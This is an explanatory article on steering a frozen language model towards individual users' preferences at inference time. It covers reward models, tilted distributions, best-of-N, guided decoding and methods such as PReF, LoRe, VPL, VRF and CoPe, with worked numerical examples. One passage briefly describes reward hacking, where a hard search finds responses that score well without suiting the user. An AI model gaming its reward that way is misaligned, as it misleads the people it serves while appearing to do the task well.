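# Modelling latent user preferences in inference-time alignment of language models

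## Steering a frozen model towards one user's preferences

Inference-time alignment methods steer a language model while it generates text, without changing its weights. The more common approach is to collect people's judgements of model outputs and train the model further to fit them better, which produces one model for everybody. But people want different things from an answer. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of an expert and a beginner who ask the same question, and adds that one person's wishes also change with the occasion. An inference-time method can serve all of them from a single shared model by adding a correction for whoever is asking. Computing that correction requires an estimate of the person's preferences, which are latent, so the system has to infer them from recorded choices,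 ratings or past writing.

### How the text comes out, and what a private model costs

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the prefix (the part of the response that exists so far), and normalising the scores gives each token a probability. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token, while sampling draws one at random, favouring higher scores. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both rules from one objective, which balances expected model score against a regularising term. The new token joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A frozen model with fixed decoding settings, or base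 model, therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, as *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) points out. Steering shifts that distribution towards responses that a given user would like better.

One could instead train extra weights for each user, usually as a small adapter added to the frozen model. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) count 4.19 million parameters in one such adapter, so storing adapters for 1,024 users takes 8.60 GB. Their own design shares nearly all its components between users and fits only eight numbers for each, which reduces the total to about 151 MB. Training time also grows with the number of users. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed about 20 seconds to train an adapter for one user, but 0.57 seconds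 to generate one from the user's profile with a shared network. That network took 27,167 seconds to train, so it saves time overall only after roughly 1,450 users.

A large company could bear both costs, although they grow with the number of users and recur whenever tastes change. Data is the harder limit. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a separate model on one person's preferences takes thousands of data points, and most people will never supply that many. Much of that data would also teach the model things it could have learned from other users. Sui and colleagues took 32 directions (0.8% of the available dimensions) from the adapters of one group of users and found that they accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions.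 Removing the directions of the general task adapter barely altered the result, so the shared task alone does not explain the overlap.

These two designs still insert weights or corrections into the network. Reward-based steering leaves the base model unchanged and affects only the choice of output. A separate reward model scores text, and adapting to a different user means changing the scores. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can be smaller than the model it steers and can work with any base model.

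### A number that would explain the choices

People find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to score either one, so most systems collect comparisons. To make these usable by a decoder, researchers assume that each user has a reward r(x, y), a number for every prompt x and complete response y that is higher when the response suits that user better. Nobody observes this reward, and the only justification for assuming it is that it would explain the user's choices.

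The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between reward and choice. If a user compares responses 1 and 2 to the same prompt, then

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first response has reward 2 and the second has reward 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the user picks the first response. A gap of 3 raises that chance to about 95%, and a gap of 0 makes it 50%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula.

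Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so rewards of 102 and 101 would predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This is harmless when steering within one prompt, but a reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another do not show which response pleased the user more. The size of the gap between two rewards on the same prompt measures how consistently the user chooses, so a user with mild but consistent preferences will get larger gaps than one with strong but erratic preferences.

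The standard practice is to fit a single reward model, called a pooled reward model, to all users' comparisons. Suppose 70% of users always choose the shorter of two answers and 30% always choose the longer. The best pooled fit gives the shorter answer a reward that is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It therefore predicts that every user has a 70% chance of choosing the shorter answer, when the true chance is 100% for some users and 0% for the others. A system steered by this model would favour shorter answers even for the 30% of users who prefer longer ones.

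### The distribution to aim for

With a user reward in hand, the tempting course is to search for the response with the highest value. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* warns that such a search can settle on unnatural text which the base model would hardly ever produce. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which it learned, and a hard enough search will find responses that score well without being better for the user, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual objective therefore charges for departures from the base model:

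expected reward − β × KL(steered distribution ‖ base model).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To estimate it here, we draw responses from the steered distribution, divide each response's probability under that distribution by its probability under the base model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If steering eliminates responses that hold half of the base model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β allows strong steering.

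The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

tilted(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a proof of a few lines. For any candidate distribution q, the objective rearranges into

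β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ tilted).

The first term does not depend on q. The second term is never positive and is zero only when q is the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

Tilting multiplies the base model's odds of producing one response rather than another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. For a gap of 1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the factor equals the odds that a Bradley-Terry user would choose the better response, so the base model's odds and the user's odds have equal weight. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the tilted odds nor the user's choice probabilities, so comparisons are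 enough to define the target even though they leave that constant undetermined.

They do not provide a practical way to sample from it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, so inference-time methods have to approximate.

### Judging finished responses or judging prefixes

The simplest approximation is best-of-N, which samples N complete responses from the base model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. N replaces β as the control on steering strength, with a larger N steering more strongly. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier work had taken for the exact value. They also showed that the chosen response scores higher than a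 fresh sample from the base model, on the same reward, at most N/(N + 1) of the time. For N = 16 these limits are 1.84 and 94%. The true divergence can be far smaller. For example, if the base model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N, and the divergence never exceeds log 2 for any N.

The main advantage of best-of-N is that the reward model only has to judge complete text, which is what it learned to do from comparisons. The drawback is that the system generates N responses to show the user one, and it must also score them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that scoring a pool with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating the pool. Selection also can't return a response that the base model didn't generate: if one response in a thousand would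 suit the user, a pool of 16 contains such a response less than 2% of the time. Ma and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the usual difficulty. When they selected responses using the evaluation measure itself, word overlap with what the user had actually written, results kept improving as the pool grew. With general-purpose reward models, results stopped improving almost at once. The pools therefore contained good candidates that the reward models failed to find, at least by that rather literal measure of personal fit.

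Reward-guided decoding produces a single response and intervenes at each token. The generic rule is

score of a token = log(base probability of the token) + token score,

after which the decoder takes the token with the highest total or samples in proportion to exp(total). Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, set the token score to a weight times the reward of the prefix with the candidate token attached. The weight corresponds to 1/β. To save work they considered only the k most probable tokens, usually ten. The normalising sum now runs over a handful of tokens, and the impossible Z(x) has disappeared from the calculation.

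One step shows the rule at work. A user who likes plain language asks why the sky is blue, and the prefix reads "The sky is blue because sunlight". Take three candidate tokens, with invented rewards for the text that each would create:

| Next token | Base probability | Estimated reward | Steered probability, β = 1 | Steered probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scatters | 0.60 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
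| undergoes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| bounces | 0.10 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

At β = 0.5, the token score of "bounces" is 2/0.5 = 4. Adding its log-probability of −2.30 gives a total of 1.70. The total for "scatters" is −0.51 + 2 = 1.49, so greedy decoding chooses "bounces". At β = 1, the totals are −0.30 for "bounces" and 0.49 for "scatters", so it chooses "scatters". At both values of β, "undergoes", which is likely to be followed by a technical term, loses most of its probability. The decoder appends the chosen token and repeats the calculation for the next position.

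Khanov and colleagues reported that their rule raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. Part of that gain is circular, because the same reward model was used both to steer decoding and to score the responses. GPT-4, used as an outside judge, preferred the steered responses or called a tie in 64.33% of cases. Average reward rose with the weight up to a point, then fell. With ten candidates per step, the rule needs 1,280 reward evaluations for a 128-token response, though each one can reuse the computation already done for the prefix.

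In direct comparisons, selecting among whole responses has tended to work better than guided decoding. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested both kinds of method on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness and got the best inference-time results from best-of-N. Ma and colleagues, working on personal writing, used guided decoding to recover part of the gain from selection while generating only one response, but most of the gain still required a pool of candidates.

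The table shows the likely reason. "The sky is blue because sunlight bounces" is only part of a response, and the user has never expressed a view on it. It might grow into a clear explanation or a muddled one. Rashid and colleagues note that people find such fragments hard to compare, and they prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may assign any value to a prefix. A decoder that matched the tilted distribution exactly would score each token by the soft value of the extended prefix, divided by β. The soft value is β log Z computed from that prefix onwards, so the decoder would have to account for every possible continuation.

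The worked step also assumed that the user's rewards of 1, 0 and 2 were already known. Any method of this kind has to solve three problems to obtain such rewards. It has to represent the user with a description short enough to store for millions of people, yet detailed enough to distinguish someone who prefers plain words from someone who prefers precise ones. It has to estimate that description from the few choices the user was willing to make. And it has to score individual tokens even though the user has only judged whole responses.

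## Representing a user by weights or by a learned code

A pooled reward model has no input that identifies the person choosing. With only two responses in the data, as in the earlier case of short and long answers, the size of the majority turns into the strength of a single shared taste. With three responses the fit can get the majority wrong as well. Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40% rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one last. Nobody deviates from their ranking, and every pair appears equally often in the data. The best pooled fit then satisfies one equation for each response a, where b runs over the other two:

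sum of σ(r_a − r_b) = sum of the shares of users who choose a over b.

The right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the short answer, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for the medium one and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for the long one. Solving the equations with the long answer's reward fixed at zero gives rewards of 1.24 for the short answer and 1.55 for the medium one. The pooled model therefore ranks the medium answer first and predicts that 42% of users would choose the short answer over it, when 60% would. Including the long answer in the data reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, the short answer would lead the medium one by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

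The right-hand sums are Borda counts, which score a candidate in a vote by how often it beats the others. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for a response's comparison with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of r_a for every response. The fitted rewards therefore have the same order as the Borda counts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this link between pooled rewards and Borda counts for data with hidden context, which is anything, such as a user's identity, that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, draw on that work to warn that a majority's mild preference can override a minority's serious interests.

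Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to fit a distribution of rewards to each response, so that a wide distribution signals disagreement among users. Decoding for a particular user also requires an estimate of which side that user is on, which the distribution doesn't provide.

### Weights on shared reward features

The simplest way to bring the user in is to assume that people respond to the same few qualities and value them differently:

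r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

Each shared reward feature φ_k is a learned score for a response, and the user weights w_u are K numbers, one per feature. With six features and four bytes per weight, the weights for a million users take up 24 MB.

In this example with invented numbers, two users have weights on two features, plainness and precision. Ana's weights are 1 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0.25 and 1.

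| Response | Plainness | Precision | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Technical | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.88 |

The gap between the plain and the technical answer is 1 for Ana and −1.5 for Ben, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana a 73% chance of choosing the plain answer and Ben an 18% chance. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of users like Ana and users like Ben would give the plain answer a 46% chance and rate the two answers almost equal. The weights also apply to the mixed answer, which neither user has judged. They predict that Ana will like it best and that Ben will rank it just below the technical one. A few comparisons can be very useful because each one constrains the weights, which apply to every response.

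In practice, the features' names and values are unknown, so a method has to learn them together with the weights. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. PReF models the probability that an entry is 1 as σ(w_u · Δφ), where w_u is the user's weight vector and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. Because the weights and features are multiplied together, the likelihood has many local optima, and training from a random start gives erratic results.

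PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a sum of patterns and orders them by how much of the table they account for. Each pattern is a list of numbers for the users multiplied by a list of numbers for the pairs. If half the users always chose the opposite of the other half, subtracting 1/2 from every entry would leave a table that a single pattern could reproduce, with a plus sign for one group of users and a minus sign for the other. The leading patterns supply starting values for weights and features. Training then adjusts the weights, and a network that computes features from text, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared weights. Over ten training runs, results varied more when Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the decomposition or the penalty.

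PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, which preference datasets seldom provide. PRISM, a collection of ratings of model responses by about 1,500 people, lacks this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. Their second dataset has only simulated users, 84 in all, each with two traits such as a liking for concise responses. With fewer than ten judgements from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than a pooled model at predicting choices. On PRISM, with 40 judgements per user, using more than six features brought little further gain.

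A study with 28 volunteers tested the method. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which PReF estimated their weights, and then 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The features therefore carried over to real people, even though they came from simulated users. But the default answers weren't steered at all, so the study can't separate the benefit of fitting each person from the benefit of steering towards qualities that most people like.

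*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a linear map to a few features from the 4,096 numbers that a frozen, pretrained reward model uses to represent a prompt and response. Its loss sums over each user's own comparisons, so no two users need to have judged the same pair of responses. For a new user, LoRe keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights on them.

LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so every user's reward is a weighted average of the learned features. PReF can represent a user who dislikes formality by giving a formality feature a negative weight, whereas LoRe has to learn a separate feature for informality.

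Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted held-out choices with 71.0% accuracy for new PRISM users with about four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a pooled model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each of 20 new annotators, LoRe reached 66.7% and the pooled model 64.3% in the setting with more training data. The most varied users came from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which eight models answer each prompt and ten existing reward models score the answers. Each simulated user's preferences are a random weighted average of the ten scores. For new users in the most varied setting, LoRe reached 93.3% and the pooled model 86.4%. The human data are a harder test, because the simulated preferences have exactly the form that LoRe assumes.

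Weights can also come from a user's recorded attributes, such as age and education. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) computes them from these attributes using a low-rank matrix. This provides weights for users who have made no comparisons, but it gives two users with the same attributes the same reward function.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

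Comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to a constant, which may differ between users. Ana's reward of 2 for the plain answer and Ben's of 0.5 therefore do not show that Ana likes it more, and averaging such rewards over users to find a response that suits everyone is unjustified.

Factorisation adds a second freedom, because different features and weights can give the same rewards. Multiplying every plainness score by ten and dividing everyone's weight on it by ten leaves every reward unchanged. Plainness and precision can also be replaced by their sum and their difference. Ana's weights then become 0.75 on the sum and 0.25 on the difference, and Ben's become 0.625 and −0.375. The plain answer scores 2 on both new features, so Ana's reward is still 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and Ben's is still 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. More generally, Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible matrix can transform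 the features without changing the rewards if its inverse transforms the weights.

This does not affect steering, because best-of-N and the tilted distribution depend only on the total reward. It does matter when someone interprets the weights themselves. Ben's weights were both positive in the first description, but one is negative in the second, so a negative weight is not evidence of a dislike unless something fixes the features. Distances between users can also change, which can alter any grouping of users by similarity. Retraining the feature network may make every stored weight meaningless, even if the new network predicts choices just as well, so a service that updates its features has to refit its users' weights or find the matrix that connects the two versions.

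One can fix the features by convention. Shenfeld and colleagues ordered theirs by how much variation each explained in the simulated data, and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at either end of each feature. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits they had built into the simulated users. Real tastes may be correlated, in which case the direction that explains the most variation can blend several of them. LoRe's constraint removes much of the freedom to change the features, since most transformations would make some user's weights negative. Features can still swap places, and other changes remain possible when no user is at the extremes.

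The scale of the features also affects estimation. A penalty on squared weights favours features with large values, because a small weight on them is enough to explain a choice. Multiplying a feature by ten cuts the penalty for the same effect to a hundredth, whereas rotating the features leaves the penalty unchanged. Two sets of features that can express the same rewards may therefore give different estimates for a user with five comparisons, but nearly the same estimate for a user with five hundred.

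In principle, comparisons do determine the overall size of one user's weights, through how consistently the user chooses. But if some set of weights correctly predicts all of a user's few choices, scaling those weights up always makes the choices more probable, so only the penalty limits their size. The size then affects decoding, since doubling the reward in exp(reward/β) has the same effect as halving β. Two users with identical tastes could get noticeably different strengths of steering because one of them happened to make an inconsistent choice.

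Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales differed between users, so they replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the user would choose a response over others in the data, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user. This is in effect a Borda count for a single user. It avoids mixing different people's tastes, but it makes a response's score depend on which other responses it is compared with. It also compresses large differences, because once a response beats nearly all the others, further improvement barely raises its score.

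### Codes inferred from a user's comparisons

A weighted sum restricts how a user and a response can be combined. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li and colleagues, 2024) conditioned a reward model on a learned representation of each user, built from information about that person. Poddar and colleagues later introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which needs only a few of the user's comparisons. VPL represents the user by a code z, a short list of numbers, and uses a neural network to compute the reward r(x, y, z), which need not be linear in z.

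An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons, each given as a language model's numerical summaries of the chosen and rejected responses. It processes each comparison separately, combines the results through an attention layer, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over codes. A decoder network takes a code drawn from that distribution and the summary of a new response, and outputs a reward. The model needs no fitting for a new user because one pass through the encoder produces the code.

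Exact training would require averaging the likelihood over every possible code, which is intractable. VPL instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood when the constant c equals 1:

average log-probability of the user's choices given z − c × KL(code distribution ‖ standard normal).

The first term rewards codes that help to predict choices. The second pulls all users' codes towards a common region, so that the decoder is trained on codes like those of future users. It also penalises the encoder for every bit of information that the code carries about the user.

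Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language data with simulated users. In the simplest set, two kinds of user agree on their most and least favourite pets but disagree about the order of the two in between. On the pairs where they disagree, VPL with a GPT-2 model predicted every choice correctly, compared with 63.3% for the pooled model and 70.6% for Siththaranjan and colleagues' method. A second set used scored responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset, with one kind of user following the scores for helpfulness and the other those for honesty. VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly and the pooled model 49.8%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all kinds of user agreed, which left the pooled model few shared preferences to learn, so the gap overstates how much a code would add on ordinary prompts.

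Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's code can stop carrying information about the user. The encoder then returns the same distribution for every user, the decoder's output no longer depends on the code, and the system works as a pooled reward model. This failure, known as posterior collapse, also occurs in other models of the same type. The training objective makes collapse easy because the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone, a noisy code adds little at first, and a code that doesn't depend on the user reduces the KL penalty to zero.

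To detect collapse, Kim and Kim counted the dimensions of the code whose mean varied appreciably between users. With data from four kinds of user, they found no such dimensions for either of two Llama 3 models at any of three KL weights from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With two kinds of user, the code collapsed at the smallest weight but not at the middle one, so a strong KL penalty can't be the whole explanation for collapse.

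A code that varies between users may still be useless. On the data with two kinds of user, the smaller Llama model reached 62.4% accuracy when 88% of the code's dimensions were active and 62.0% when none were. The pooled model reached 62.3%. (It scored near 50% in Poddar and colleagues' test, which suggests that this version of the data keeps many pairs on which both kinds of user agree.)

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an imaginary opposite for each user, made by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of that user's comparisons. In a run of VPL that had not collapsed, they saw that the swap reversed the sign of the mean code and left the variance almost unchanged. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this mirror into training with an additional loss:

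½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η × ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

Here μ is the mean code, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and η balances the two parts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the encoder ignores its input, a user and their opposite get the same mean, and the first part is at its maximum of 1. It falls to zero if the encoder gives them opposite means.

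Weights have this mirror property without an extra loss term. If PReF fits weights w to a set of choices, reversing every choice gives −w, because −w predicts the reversed choices exactly as well as w predicted the originals, and the penalty on squared weights is the same for both. LoRe's weights cannot reverse this way because they are non-negative. The imaginary users with opposite choices need not resemble real people, since someone who reversed every choice would also pick wrong answers over right ones. They are used only to make the learned code depend on which response the user chose.

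SPL also reshapes the normal distribution over codes into a more flexible one, using the information that flips under the swap to shift the code and the information that doesn't flip to stretch it, and it scales the code's influence on the reward with the strength of the user's signal. With the smaller Llama model, SPL raised accuracy on four kinds of user from 57.0% to 61.6%, and on two kinds from 62.4% to 63.3%. The code stayed active in every setting Kim and Kim tried, and training took 13.6 GPU-hours instead of 13.4. But the users were simulated and fell into a few sharply defined types, so the results do not show how well a code can capture tastes that vary by degree.

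### Uncertain weights

PReF and LoRe output a single best estimate of a user's weights, however many comparisons it is based on. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) combines weights with a VPL-style encoder to track how reliable the estimate is. In its method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the encoder turns each comparison separately into a normal distribution over a shared space of preferences. VRF multiplies these distributions, which averages their means weighted by precision (one over the variance). If one comparison gives mean 1 with variance 1, and another gives mean 3 with variance 0.25, the precisions are 1 and 4. The combined mean is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6, and the combined variance is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

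This rule reduces the variance with each new comparison, even one that contradicts the others. Means of 3 and 3 would have given the same combined variance as means of 1 and 3. The method has no direct measure of inconsistency, so a user with scattered tastes can look uncertain only if the encoder assigns high variance to their individual comparisons. This sometimes happens. Lee and colleagues show a PRISM user whose choices span five styles with more uncertainty than one whose choices fit two, with ten comparisons each.

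Each shared reward feature also has a normal distribution in the same space. VRF measures the distance between the user's distribution and each feature's, using the squared differences between their means and between their standard deviations, and gives closer features more weight. As in LoRe, the weights are positive and sum to one. If all features had the same standard deviation, uncertainty about the user would add the same amount to every distance and leave the weights unchanged. When the standard deviations differ, greater uncertainty shifts weight towards features with larger ones, which does not necessarily make the weights more equal.

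VRF also makes more cautious predictions when a user's features disagree. Suppose a user has weights of 0.5 on two features, and the first response leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The average gap is 1, and the variance around it is 4. VRF discounts the gap by dividing it by √(1 + π × 4/8), or about 1.60, which lowers the predicted chance of choosing the first response from 73% to 65%. During training, the discount reduces the influence of pairs on which the features conflict, but it never changes which response scores higher. The variance reflects only the spread across the user's weighted features, so a user whose equal weights are well established from thousands of comparisons gets the same discount as a new user with the same weights.

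Lee and colleagues compared VRF with the earlier methods and with PAL on the datasets that Bose and colleagues used. PAL represents a user as a point in a space and, in one version, scores a response by its distance from that point. The table shows the results of Lee and colleagues' rerun beside the 2025 figures from Bose and colleagues, measured as accuracy on held-out choices by new users, with PersonalLLM in its most varied setting.

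| Method | PersonalLLM, 2025 | PersonalLLM, 2026 rerun | PRISM, 2025 | PRISM, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.4% | 90.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 86.9% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | – | 95.1% | – | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared in the rerun, although new users there had more than twice as many comparisons. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model now beats all the earlier personal methods, including PReF, which reached 94.4% on users from its training data but only 81.1% on new ones. Bose and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained an entire small language model, which gives a pooled reward more room to improve. In both tests, the team's own method came first. Together, the tests support only the modest conclusion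 that modelling the user has added between about one and ten percentage points on real people's choices, and that part of this variation comes from how well each team trained the pooled baseline.

VRF's gains in reliability are clearer. On PRISM, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual choice rates fell from 0.084 for the pooled model to 0.027 for VRF. On the Reddit summaries, the same measure improved with 100 training comparisons per user and got slightly worse with 150. Removing the discount for conflicting features cut overall accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model. VRF also computes a new user's weights quickly, taking 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the comparisons, against 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient steps.

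### Taking the user from the generator's own states

All these methods run a separate network over each candidate response, and most need labelled comparisons from the user. The ranking model of Ma and colleagues avoids both. They call it factorised because it separates scoring from language understanding, although it has no user weights or shared reward features. The base model has already processed the question, a text profile of the user and its own response. A small network takes the base model's final internal state for each of these three texts and outputs a score. The state for the profile represents the user, and is computed once per prompt and reused for every candidate.

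The default network has 2.8 million parameters. Its training labels come from the word overlap between sampled candidates and what the user wrote, so nobody has to compare responses. It beat four general-purpose reward models of seven to eight billion parameters on all nine datasets when choosing among 64 candidates. An eight-billion-parameter reward model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each dataset did better, but scoring with it took about ten thousand times as long. The labels limit what the small network can learn, because they reward resemblance to the user's past writing, and a person may want answers that are very different from their own prose.

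The same network can steer decoding. When the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain, Ma and colleagues compute which small change to the model's current internal state would raise the score fastest, and favour the tokens that fit that change. On short texts and long answers, this did about as well as picking the best of two to four finished responses. However, the network learned from complete responses, so its scores for partial responses are extrapolations.

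Ma and colleagues also tested whether user representations affected which responses were selected. On three sets of product and business recommendations, they fitted PReF, LoRe, VPL and PAL to labelled comparisons from each user, then gave every user somebody else's weights, code or profile. The overlap scores of the selected responses ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27, and the swap changed them by at most 0.0008 for any trained method, including their own. Every candidate had been generated from a prompt containing the user's profile, so the candidates were already personalised, and the methods mostly picked responses that would have scored well for anyone. A user's weights or code can change the output only if the candidates differ in ways that users disagree about. Candidates generated without the user's profile differ more in these ways.

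## Reading a user's reward from a language model's own probabilities

Weights and codes both depend on a trained network that turns text into a reward. A second family of methods compares two sets of next-token probabilities instead, without training such a network. One set comes from a model that has information about the user, such as a written preference or an adapter trained on their past writing, and the other comes from a model without that information. If the information makes a token more probable, these methods treat the increase as a sign that the user would like that token.

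### From two probabilities to a token score

The justification comes from reading the tilted distribution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged its formula to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [tilted(y | x) / base(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect steering. If some model already generated text according to one user's tilted distribution, the log-ratio of its probabilities to the base model's would give that user's reward up to scale and a constant. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and these methods use the individual terms as token scores, although the equation guarantees only the total over a whole response. They set the implicit user reward of a token to its log-ratio and choose β themselves:

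token score = (1/β) × log [P(token | prefix, user information) / P(token | prefix)].

Take the earlier prefix, "The sky is blue because sunlight", and suppose that adding "this user likes plain language" to the prompt changes the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Without the preference | With the preference | Log-ratio | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
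| scatters | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| undergoes | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| bounces | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

At β = 1 the base probabilities cancel, and steering gives the same result as putting the preference in the model's prompt. The calculation is therefore useful only when β is below 1, which exaggerates the effect of the user information, or when the log-ratio is computed with one model and is used to steer another.

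### User information in an adapter

*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung et al., 2025) introduces CoPe, a method that needs texts the user has written. CoPe starts from a task model, already trained on other people's texts for the same writing task, and trains a private adapter on the user's texts. For a second round of training, the task model generates three responses to each prompt, and CoPe takes the one with the lowest log-ratio as an example of what the user would not write. It pairs this response with the user's real text and trains to widen the gap between their log-ratios, using the Bradley-Terry formula with log-ratios as rewards.

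At each token, CoPe runs the model with and without the user's adapter. It discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the user's model, since a very improbable token can still have a large ratio. From the rest it picks the token with the highest value of

log P(token | user's model) − α log P(token | task model),

with α at 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones. For α below 1, dividing this expression by 1 − α doesn't change which token wins, and turns it into the earlier rule with β = 1 − α. CoPe therefore exaggerates the adapter's effect by a factor of 1.43 or 1.11. With the probabilities in the table, the adapter alone would choose "scatters", and so would CoPe at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.3 it would choose "bounces".

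Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on five tasks, such as writing headlines and product reviews, for the 100 users with the longest histories. They compared the output with what the user had actually written using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On average, CoPe scored 10.57% higher than the task model and 5.67% higher than an adapter without the extra training or the contrast. For scientific abstracts, the adapter alone scored 0.218, the contrast raised this to 0.232, and adding the training on pairs raised it to 0.239. For headlines, the whole gain was from 0.181 to 0.184. These users had between about 260 and 1,300 past texts each, depending on the task, and each needed a private adapter, so CoPe brings back the storage and data requirements that steering a shared model was meant to avoid.

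### User information in prompts

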